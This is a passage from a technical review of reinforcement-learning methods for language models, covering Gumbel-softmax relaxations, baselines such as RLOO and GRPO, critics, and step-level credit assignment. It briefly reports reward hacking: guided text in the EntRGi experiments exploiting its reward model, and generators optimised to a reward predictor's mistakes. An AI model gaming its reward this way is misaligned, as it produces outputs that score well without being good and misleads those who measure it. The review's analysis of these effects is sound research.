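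| Task | Supervised | Differentiable blend | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.80 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

The middle column shows results for the method that passed a blend of the most likely words to the next step. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that optimising the test metric directly works better than making generation differentiable, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two choices because the differentiable method didn't optimise the metric.

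MIXER's gains were also specific to the metric used in training, and a closely related metric could get worse. The supervised network's summaries scored 8.16 on BLEU. Training on BLEU raised the score to 9.32, but the network trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80.

Today's methods start from a pretrained language model, whereas MIXER had to build a good starting point itself, and they usually apply the reward to the whole output from the first step.

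### Making the sampling differentiable

The alternative to the score-function estimator is to replace each sampled token with something that has a derivative. The usual construction starts by drawing a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token i with logit aᵢ, and computing the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), which follows a Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest aᵢ + gᵢ is an exact sample from the softmax probabilities. All the randomness now comes from noise that doesn't depend on the weights, but picking the highest value still has no useful derivative.

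Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced this choice with a second softmax:

ŷᵢ = exp((aᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((aⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The result is a set of shares that sum to one. The temperature τ controls how evenly they spread. In the toy case, suppose the noise for A, B, C and D is 0.2, −0.1, 1.8 and 0.5, so that C wins:

| τ | A | B | C | D | Derivative of C's share with respect to its logit |
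|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | almost 0 |

At a high temperature, the blend does not resemble any answer the model could give. At a low temperature, it nearly matches a real answer, but the derivative is almost always close to zero and occasionally enormous, when two tokens nearly tie. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) states formally that the estimate is biased and that its variance grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

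In *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding*, Gu, Im and Li (2017) tried temperatures of 5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 and got the best translations at 0.5 and much worse ones at 5. Large vocabularies make the noise harder to control. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) adds Gumbel noise to the internal reasoning steps of a chess-playing language model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. It divides the logits by the temperature before adding the noise, so the temperature also changes how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model almost always chose the top token, and at 8 its output was incoherent. The paper therefore uses a temperature of 4 and limits each choice to the 20 most likely tokens.

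Blending causes another error in text. A language model converts each token to an *embedding*, a vector that it looks up in a table. A blend of 64% C and 29% A produces a mixture of vectors that matches no token from its training. Gu and colleagues found that these errors build up from word to word, even at low temperatures.

They therefore used a *straight-through* estimator, which passes the real sampled token forward but uses the blend's derivative in the backward pass. The gradient is still biased, because it is computed for a blend that the model never received as input. On four translation tasks, this method beat REINFORCE by an average of 0.26 BLEU points when both picked the most likely word at each step. However, REINFORCE optimised BLEU, while the straight-through version optimised the likelihood under a second translation model. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations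 at each step, the straight-through version scored slightly below supervised training on two of the four tasks.

Interest in the approach has returned with large models. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) proposes replacing policy gradients with Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients when training on human preferences, because policy gradients are so noisy.

Relaxations such as Gumbel-softmax work only if the reward is differentiable. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for experiments in which two networks learn to communicate, lets users switch between Gumbel-softmax and REINFORCE with a small change in the code. Gumbel-softmax requires the receiving network and the loss to be differentiable, whereas REINFORCE also works when the loss is just 0 or 1. A Python interpreter can't run a program whose third token is 64% a plus sign and 29% a minus sign, and a person can't rate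 a sentence made of such mixtures. Training a network to predict the test result or the rating would provide a derivative, but the generator would then be optimised for the predictor's output, including its mistakes.

Gumbel noise can also be useful when the reward isn't differentiable. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) lets a model reason in blends of tokens and uses the noise to work out how the token probabilities should change, given only a final score from the verifier.

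### Reward gradients in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models suit reward gradients better than models that write from left to right. They start with a text made entirely of masked positions and fill in a few at a time, so a program can adjust the probabilities at all the remaining positions before fixing any of them. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* does this with a method called EntRGi, which gives the reward model a mixture of a sampled token's embedding and the blended embedding at each masked position. The weight on the sampled token is the entropy at that position divided by its maximum possible value. The reward model therefore receives mostly a real token where the generator is unsure, and mostly the blend where the generator is nearly certain, since the blend there lies close to a real token and is safe to use.

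With four outputs per prompt from a 7-billion-weight model, EntRGi's best output scored 3.91 on one benchmark, compared with 2.99 for best-of-4 and 3.62 for a pure straight-through method. Feeding in the blend alone scored 3.95 there, although EntRGi won on the other two benchmarks. These scores come from the same reward model that guided the text. The improvement over best-of-4 was much smaller when a separate judge model scored the outputs, from 4.15 to 4.25. The judge's scores fell sharply with more than four gradient steps between rounds of unmasking, a sign that the text was exploiting the reward model.

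The guided outputs can also serve as training data. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on them improved its reward by up to 70% more than one trained with a version of GRPO for diffusion models. But backpropagating through the reward model takes extra computation, and training reached a given reward in less clock time in only one of four settings.

For other language models, *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues) refines token logits by gradient steps during generation, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes gradients as an alternative to drawing many samples.

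### Does attention carry the missing signal?

A differentiable path from the reward would show how a small change at one position affects the reward. GRPO has no such path, gives every token in an output the same advantage and trains no critic, yet it works well on long texts. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* proposes an explanation. During backpropagation, derivatives of later tokens' log-probabilities flow back through attention to the model's internal states at earlier positions. The hypothesis is that these derivatives approximate the *value gradient*, the rate at which the expected reward changes as an internal state changes.

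The proof covers an idealised model in which actions are continuous quantities with added noise and everything from the first state to the reward is differentiable. Under these conditions, the score-function gradient for a single action has the same average as a gradient that passes through the action itself. The signal passed back through the whole sequence then equals the value gradient on average. Neither condition holds here, because a language model chooses discrete tokens and a test suite has no derivative.

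The paper argues that backpropagation omits little in real models. It covers the route through attention and omits only the route through the sampled token. The paper bounds this omission by C·√(H/log V), where H is the entropy of the token choice, V is the vocabulary size and C is an unspecified constant. Pretrained models are nearly certain of most tokens, so H is usually small. But the bound shrinks only about 4.5-fold when entropy falls twentyfold, and it is loosest at uncertain tokens, where the choice may matter most. Errors can also grow along a long text. The argument also relies on an assumption from the idealised proof, that the immediate signals at each token agree on average. REINFORCE remains correct regardless, because its gradient for the weights is right on average without the missing route.

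The hypothesis also predicts when training should help most: when the value signal is strong and the model has *headroom*, meaning that it already produces better outputs which training could make more common. The paper measures headroom as

(1/α) · log E[exp(αR)] − E[R],

where α is a positive constant. This is the amount by which the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/α beats the unchanged model. In the toy case with α = 2, it is 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.21. It is zero for a model that always fails and for one that always succeeds.

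To test the prediction, the researchers applied 10 to 30 GRPO updates to each of 20 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of pretraining. The product of signal and headroom had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement in reward. The task was to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability of the correct label, which is differentiable. Since the answer was a single token, the experiment couldn't show whether the signal persists when the model samples thousands of tokens and the reward is a pass/fail test at the end.

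## Reducing noise with baselines and value estimates

Subtracting a baseline b from every reward makes the score-function estimate less noisy at almost no cost. The estimate from one sampled output becomes

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, give the short proof that this leaves the average unchanged. The baseline's contribution to the average is

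E[b · ∇ log π(y | x)] = b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The first step moves b outside the sum, which is allowed only if b is the same whichever output was sampled. The baseline can therefore depend on the prompt, a reference solution or other independently drawn outputs, but not on the output being scored or its reward. The same proof works for a single token if we condition on the earlier tokens as well as the prompt, so a token's baseline can also depend on those earlier tokens.

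The natural baseline in the toy case is the prompt's value, 0.20. For C's logit it changes the estimates as follows:

| | Sample is A or B (80%) | Sample is C (15%) | Sample is D (5%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0 | +0.85 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.095 |
| Baseline of 0.20 | +0.03 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.056 |

Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient now takes about 390 samples instead of 660. Wrong answers, which used to contribute nothing, now raise C's logit slightly.

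### Comparing outputs for the same prompt

With a real model the value is unknown, but the program can estimate it by sampling K outputs for the same prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) gives each output the average reward of the other K − 1 as its baseline. GRPO uses the average of all K, including the output's own reward, and in its original form then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of four with one success:

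| Reward | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage before division | GRPO advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

GRPO's average breaks the independence condition, because each output's own reward is part of its baseline. The damage is slight. If bᵢ is the leave-one-out baseline, the group average is (Rᵢ + (K − 1)bᵢ)/K, and subtracting it from Rᵢ leaves

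((K − 1)/K) · (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the two advantages differ only by this constant factor, which is 0.75 for groups of four and 0.94 for groups of 16. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO is RLOO with a slightly smaller step.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, since the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. A success gets an advantage of 1.73 when a quarter of its group succeeds, but 1 when half does. *Thomson* (2026) describes training on several collections of prompts, with normalisation to keep collections whose rewards vary more from dominating the gradient.

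If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero under either method. At a success rate of 20%, this happens in 41% of groups of four (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), 17% of groups of eight and 3% of groups of 16. At a success rate of 1%, it happens in 92% of groups of eight. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, discards such groups. A baseline from another source would keep some of this signal, since four failures on a prompt that the model usually solves are informative.

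### More outputs or more prompts?

A leave-one-out average is a noisy estimate. Its variance is p(1 − p)/(K − 1), so at a success rate of 0.20 and K = 4 its standard deviation is 0.23, larger than the value it estimates. It still lowers the variance for C's logit to 0.063, compared with 0.095 with no baseline and 0.056 with the exact value. Even using a single other output as the baseline lowers it to 0.077.

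Bigger groups make the baseline more accurate, but with a fixed number of outputs per update they leave room for fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues split the variance of the gradient into two parts. For B outputs in total and m per prompt, it is

Σ_w/B + (m/B) · Σ_b,

where Σ_w measures how much gradients vary between outputs for the same prompt, and Σ_b how much the average gradient varies between prompts. Only the second part depends on m. Drawing 64 outputs from eight prompts makes it eight times as large as drawing one output from each of 64 prompts. The formula takes the baseline as given, though, and a group baseline needs at least two outputs.

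To check the prediction, Choi and colleagues gave every prompt a fixed baseline and compared one output per prompt with eight. Gradients were noisier with eight outputs at every step, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains than when all were mathematics. In full training runs on six domains, RLOO with two outputs per prompt averaged 56.4% across 17 benchmarks on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and DAPO with eight averaged 56.8%. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, RLOO averaged 48.3% and DAPO 48.0%. The extra prompts seem to have made up for the very crude baseline that two outputs provide, although DAPO differs from RLOO in other ways too.

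### What a critic adds

A critic estimates the baseline from a single output. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer changed to produce one number instead of token probabilities. It estimates a value for every partial output. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), once the usual method for training chat models on human preferences, trains a critic alongside the policy.

The simplest training target for the critic is the final reward, called a *Monte Carlo* target. If the toy model produces C, the target is 1 at every position of that text. If it produces A, the target is 0. Over many texts, a squared-error loss moves the critic's predictions towards the true values: 0.20 at the start, 0.23 after the A/C token and 0.14 after the B/D token. Monte Carlo targets are correct on average but noisy, because each one is either 0 or 1. A *bootstrapped* target instead uses the critic's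 own prediction one token later. At the start of the text, this target is 0.23 or 0.14, so it varies much less, but it includes any error in the critic's prediction.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two for the policy's advantages. With no discounting and a single reward at the end, let δₜ be the change in predicted value caused by token t, with the actual reward taking the place of the prediction after the last token. The advantage of token t is then

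Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward minus the value before the token, R − V. At λ = 0, only the immediate change in predicted value remains. The table shows the advantage of the first A/C token in the toy case, treating the rest of the answer as one more token. The last column assumes a faulty critic that predicts 0.10 after this token instead of 0.23.

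| λ | Text becomes C | Text becomes A | Average, accurate critic | Average, faulty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.42 | −0.08 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.10 |

Lowering λ removes noise without adding bias if the critic is accurate. But a faulty critic can make training at low λ reduce the probability of the more promising token, and more samples don't correct the mistake. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias.

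λ is hard to choose for long texts. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 positions earlier. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888, which leaves a weight of 40% over 8,192 tokens, and got clearly higher rewards than with λ = 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. They note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that did most to popularise training without critics, compared only 0.95 and 1. That comparison would have missed the useful values in between.

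### Why many teams dropped critics

Some methods omit the value network, or critic, partly because it requires extra computation and memory. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a critic as large as the policy raises the computation per training step by 80%. It also needs memory for its own weights, gradients and optimiser state. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) used PPO's update rule with RLOO advantages because a separate value network may add computation and complexity without improving results. *Thomson* likewise lists the absence of a value network among the advantages of GSPO. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced that algorithm and credits it with improvements in the Qwen3 models.

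The other reason is that critics are hard to train. A critic has to learn thousands of values per text from one number at the end, while the policy it evaluates keeps changing. Shan and colleagues kept the policy fixed, using an 8-billion-weight model, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to predict its success on mathematics problems. They measured the true value of about 14,000 partial solutions by having the policy finish each one 16 times. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and at every size the error varied sharply between ten runs that differed only in the random seed.

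They attribute this partly to the architecture. An ordinary critic estimates a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential reasoning steps it can take. Working out whether a half-finished proof will succeed may take many more. The formal version of the argument shows that no such network can compute some value functions, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds. This result concerns worst cases and doesn't establish that the values of ordinary mathematics problems are among them, so the scaling experiment is better evidence.

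### Giving the critic the answer

When partial solutions are hard to judge, including a correct solution in the critic's input makes the task easier. This reference solution exists before the policy writes anything, so it satisfies the independence condition, and the policy never receives it. Venkatraman and colleagues call a critic with this input a privileged value function. The critic can also take other outputs for the same prompt and their rewards as input, but not the verifier's comments on the current output, because those depend on the tokens being scored.

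The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model with λ = 1, so the critic could help only by reducing noise. In Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, the privileged critic received the solved grid. In a task that involved predicting programs' inputs and outputs, it received the three other outputs in the group. Training with the privileged critic led to higher rewards than training with an ordinary critic or the group average wherever they were compared. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic would have had to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average on both Sudoku and the program task.

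These experiments were small, with two or three runs per method. The Sudoku runs used four eight-GPU machines with a group average and six with a critic. The comparison between the two critics is fair because their budgets were identical, but with two more machines, the group-average runs could have sampled more outputs.

### Mixing the critic with the group average

Early in training a critic is often worse than the group average, and later it may be better. TETHER, the second method in *Le Critique*, uses a weighted average of the two as the baseline:

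b = (1 − ρ) · (leave-one-out average) + ρ · V.

Training starts at ρ = 0. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have predicted the batch's rewards with the smallest squared error, and moves a running average of ρ towards it. The updated ρ is used only from the next batch on, because fitting it to the same rewards it helps to score would break the independence condition.

Mixing the leave-one-out average with the critic's estimate can give a lower error variance than either alone. In the toy case with groups of four, the leave-one-out average has an error variance of 0.053. Suppose the critic's errors are independent of this average, with mean zero and variance 0.01. The best ρ is then 0.053/(0.053 + 0.01) ≈ 0.84, and the mixture's error variance is 0.0084.

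TETHER gave higher rewards than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. Compared with the group average, it did better on two tasks, including formal proofs in Lean, equally well on the program task, and worse on Sudoku. The Sudoku result is odd because ρ rose highest there, which means that the critic eventually predicted rewards well. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a pure critic baseline harms the policy in the early steps and that the policy never catches up. That would explain the ordinary critic's poor results, but it doesn't fully explain TETHER's, because TETHER began with the group average.

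### Critics that reason in text

Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC (generative actor-critic), has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value. GenAC splits each output into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary, the critic, a second language model, reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of analysis, and rates the chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value of a partial solution depends on the policy that will complete it. The critic also learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (R − v)², where v is its score divided by ten.

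Knowledge of the policy mattered a great deal. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached a mean squared error of 0.051, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, had an error of 0.129 when prompted to do the same task. Unlike one-pass critics, text-writing critics improved steadily with size and varied little between seeds. Their error was 20% lower than a one-pass critic's on problems like those in training, and about 50% lower on a harder, unfamiliar set of competition problems.

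The effect on the policy was more modest. After 200 steps, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Runs | Average accuracy | Computation per step, GRPO = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 49.96% | 1 |
| PPO with a pretrained one-pass critic | 3 | 50.85% | 1.8 |
| GenAC | 1 | 51.90% | 3.8 |

A single GenAC run scored 51.90%, compared with 51.23% for the best of the three PPO runs, which is encouraging but weak evidence for GenAC. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks. The methods ran for the same number of steps, but GenAC used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, including the critic's pretraining, and Shan and colleagues did not test GRPO with that much computation. They calculate that evaluating about ten segments of a long output instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's computation per step to 2.4 times GRPO's.

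### Reading the value from the policy itself

The policy's internal states may already contain a good estimate of its chances of success. POISE, a method by Choi and colleagues, uses linear regression to predict the prompt's value from numbers the policy already computes. These are the activations of one middle layer near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, plus three measures of how uncertain the token choices were. POISE refits the regression on recent outputs at every training step, which adds negligible computation.

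The activations at the end of the reasoning depend on the sampled output, so using them for that output's own baseline would bias the gradient. POISE therefore samples two outputs per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's activations. In an ablation on mathematics, the full method raised average accuracy from 25.8% to 50.1%, but a version that computed each output's baseline from its own activations reached only 40.7%. GRPO's baseline also depends on the output it is applied to, but this is harmless because it only rescales the advantages.

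On held-out mathematics problems, the regression's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured success rates, compared with 0.68 for a separately trained critic as large as the policy. On a coding set, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.06. However, the critic received only the prompt, while the regression could use a complete attempt at the problem. This fits the explanation that one-pass critics lack room to reason, since the regression uses the policy's state after the policy has already done the reasoning.

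In the six-domain training runs, the averages across the 17 benchmarks were:

| Method | Outputs per prompt | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | OLMo, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 1 | 57.2% | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

RLOO is the cleanest comparison because it used the same number of outputs as POISE and differed only in the baseline. POISE leads PPO by less than a point on both models, so the stronger argument for POISE is that it needs no second model. POISE gives every token in an output the same advantage, so, unlike a token-level critic, it can't provide values of partial outputs for assigning credit.

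### The optimal token baseline

The value is not quite the baseline with the least noise. An output's contribution to the variance depends on (R − b)² multiplied by the squared length of its gradient, ‖∇ log π(y | x)‖². The baseline should therefore lie closest to the rewards of outputs with long gradients:

b* = E[R · ‖∇ log π‖²] / E[‖∇ log π‖²].

In the toy case, the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the four logits has squared length 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where the sum runs over all four answers. This gives 0.365 for A, 0.765 for B, 1.065 for C and 1.265 for D. Rare answers have longer gradients, and here the rare answers are the correct ones, so b* is 0.35, higher than the value of 0.20. The total variance over the four logits is 0.193 with no baseline, 0.130 with the value and 0.115 with b*.

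*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to long texts. Computing the true gradient length for every token would require a separate backward pass for each one, so the paper uses the formula above with the token probabilities, which the model has already computed. The sum of these quantities from the start of an output up to token t is its weight Wₜ, and the baseline at position t is the group's average reward under these weights. Suppose one output in a group of four succeeds, and at some position its weight is 30 while each failure has 10. The baseline there is 30/60 = 0.5. If the weights later even out, it returns to 0.25. The advantage therefore changes from token to token without a critic. This change reflects how uncertain the outputs have been so far and does not measure whether a token was a good choice.

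The claim that the baseline is optimal also depends on several approximations. The exact solution contains products of gradients at different tokens. Li and colleagues replace these products by assuming that the gradients point in similar directions. They also assume that outputs for the same prompt have similar gradient lengths from position t onwards. Finally, they compute each output's baseline partly from that output's own reward and current token. The resulting bias shrinks as the group grows, but it isn't a simple rescaling as in GRPO, and it may not be small at a group size of four.

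The experiments trained models on mathematics with groups of 16. The method's peak score on the AIME 2024 competition problems was 37.3%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. When the model could also run Python code, the peak scores were 41.5% and 27.6%. Much of the difference comes from training stability. The gradients of the competing methods suddenly grew and their accuracy collapsed, within about 100 steps in most of the tool-use runs, while training with the token baseline continued. A version that used output length in place of the probability formula also collapsed early.

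According to the abstract, groups of four match the performance of groups of 32 while using over 65% fewer tokens. The supporting experiment used the token baseline at both group sizes, and the smaller groups saved 66% of tokens without tools and 68% with them. This shows that the method tolerates small groups, but not that groups of four with this baseline match GRPO with groups of 32.

### Choosing a baseline

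For short outputs and a team without spare machines, a leave-one-out average over four to eight outputs is a sensible default. It needs no extra model, and its errors average out. Larger groups make sense mainly when successes are so rare that most small groups contain none. At a success rate of one half, going from eight outputs to 16 reduces the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13 and halves the number of prompts in the batch. If the prompts come from very different domains, two outputs each may be enough, particularly with a baseline estimated from the policy's internal states. That estimate requires training code with access to the activations, whereas the optimal token baseline needs only the token probabilities.

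Long outputs strengthen the case for a critic, but length alone is a poor reason to add one. A group can't be scored until its slowest output is finished, which may leave machines idle or let the other outputs go stale. The group average also stays the same as a text starts to go right or wrong. However, the ordinary critic in *Le Critique* did badly on Sudoku, the task with the longest outputs. Better reasons to add a critic are a reference solution it can use and a budget for pretraining it. A team that already runs GRPO can train a critic in the background and let it influence the baseline only as far as its predictions justify, as TETHER does.

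The usual check on a critic is its explained variance,

1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R),

measured on new outputs before the critic trains on them. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the critic is no better than a constant, and a negative value means that it adds noise. EVPO, a method that Venkatraman and colleagues discuss, switches back to the group average whenever the figure isn't positive.

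Explained variance can miss two faults in a critic. The first is a constant error, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves explained variance unchanged. For the toy prompt, a critic that always predicts 0.20 and one that always predicts 0.70 both have an explained variance of zero, but the total gradient variance is 0.130 with the first and 0.192 with the second, about the same as with no baseline. An average advantage that stays far from zero reveals this fault. The second fault is that a critic can score well by recognising which prompts are hard, even if it can't tell a good continuation from a bad one. Shan and colleagues tested for this by generating eight continuations of the same text and measuring the true value of each. Their one-pass critic picked the best continuation 20% of the time and their text-writing critic 33%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

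## Assigning credit to tokens, steps and turns

A group average gives every token of an output the same advantage. That is a minor flaw in a short answer, but outputs have become much longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives these typical sizes:

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
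| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 turns or more |

A turn is one complete message from the model, such as a command, together with the environment's response. In one software repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If such a run fails because of a wrong command on turn 3, a shared advantage lowers the probability of the 61 later turns just as it lowers the probability of the wrong command.

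These errors cancel over many outputs because a harmless token appears in both successes and failures. The gradient is therefore correct on average, but it can take many outputs to estimate accurately. Suppose a model succeeds half the time and at some point chooses equally often between two approaches, one with a success rate of 55% and the other with 45%. The better approach has an advantage of 0.05, but each output that uses it receives a shared advantage of +0.5 or −0.5. It takes about 400 such outputs to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect.

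With so much noise, agents can learn poor habits. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained with one score per run drifted into repeating the same safe actions. RAGEN calls this failure the "echo trap".

### Credit as a change in value

Consider a four-step solution to a problem that the model solves 20% of the time. The first step finds a useful substitution, the second does routine algebra, the third makes a sign error, and the fourth gives a wrong answer. The value, here the chance of success, changes with each step:

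| Text so far ends with | Value | Credit for that step | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.2 | | |
| Step 1, substitution | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Step 2, routine algebra | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Step 3, sign error | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Step 4, wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The credit for a step is the change in value, so the credits add up to the final reward minus the initial value, 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The substitution tripled the model's chance of success, but the shared advantage makes the model less likely to use it again. The step credits make the substitution more likely and assign most of the negative credit to the sign error. The last step gets −0.1 because the model still had a one in ten chance of noticing the mistake.

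Because values depend on the policy, an excellent first step gets no credit if the model can't build on it, though it may get credit later in training. These credits are the advantages computed with a perfect critic at λ = 0. Real critics are often inaccurate, so much of the research is on other ways to measure the values.

### Fresh rollouts from the middle of a text

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates each value by sampling. At every boundary between reasoning steps, it feeds the prompt and the text so far back into the model, samples K continuations and averages their rewards. Every token in a step receives the same credit, which is the average after the step minus the average before it. At the end of the text, the actual reward replaces the average. The policy update does not train on the sampled continuations. Few reinforcement learning environments allow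 a restart from the middle of an episode, but restarting from plain text requires only a copy of the prefix.

The resulting gradient is correct on average for any K, even K = 1, but individual credits are noisy. With K = 8, the credit for the sign error in the example averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so it is usually clearly negative. The credit for the routine algebra averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a harmless step will often get a sizeable positive or negative credit. Harmless steps are common. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, hardly changed its chance of success.

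The number of tokens generated rises steeply with solution length. For a 1,000-token solution with ten equal steps, eight continuations from the start of each step total 44,000 tokens. A 10,000-token solution with steps of the same size needs about four million, because it has ten times as many starting points and the continuations are about ten times as long.

The experiments trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion weights on GSM8K and MATH, using 64 outputs per question for every method. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, although each round of training usually took longer. At the same accuracy on training problems, it was also more accurate on new ones. The 64 outputs don't include the continuations, so elapsed time is the fairer comparison. According to Zhang, typical MATH solutions are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens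 long, and the result may not hold for outputs ten times as long.

### Segments and deleted steps

Measuring value at fewer points takes fewer extra tokens. SPO (Segment Policy Optimization), one of the methods in Zhang's survey, divides the reasoning where it moves from one subproblem to the next. With five segments instead of ten, the 1,000-token solution above needs 24,000 extra tokens instead of 44,000. But the credit is less detailed. A segment covering the first three steps of the worked example would have a credit of −0.1, so the substitution would be penalized along with the sign error.

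Another approach deletes a step and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. SPRO (Self-Guided Process Reward) works this way and reports that it trains 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. Deletion undervalues steps that duplicate each other. If either of two checks would catch an error, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) avoids this by averaging a segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could be added. Each of the two checks then gets half the credit. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, or 1,024 scores for ten segments and about a million for 20, so SCAR scores only a sample of the subsets. Both deletion methods also score texts with gaps that the model would be unlikely to write, and a step's importance there may differ from its importance in the original.

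### Process reward models

One can train a *process reward model* to score each step instead of measuring values again for every output. An *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution. Once trained, either model needs only one pass over the text.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of process and outcome reward models. Paid annotators marked steps in MATH solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. The outcome reward model learned to predict only whether the final answer was right. Each model then selected its highest-scoring solution from many candidates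 for each of 500 held-out problems. The process reward model's choices were correct 78.2% of the time, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 recent examination questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 samples each, accuracy was 72.9% with the process reward model, 63.8% with the outcome reward model and 61.3% with the most common answer.

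The two models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, and all the small reward models trained on the same solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second and answer checking third, partly because answer checking accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. These experiments show that step labels produce a better reward model, but none of them trained the generator by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much such a reward model helps during training.

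Human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, an automatic alternative described in Zhang's survey, samples continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. These labels measure the chance of success, so a wrong step is marked correct if the model usually recovers from it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of labels on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5, and the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's data scored 28.9.

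### Are outcome rewards harder to learn from?

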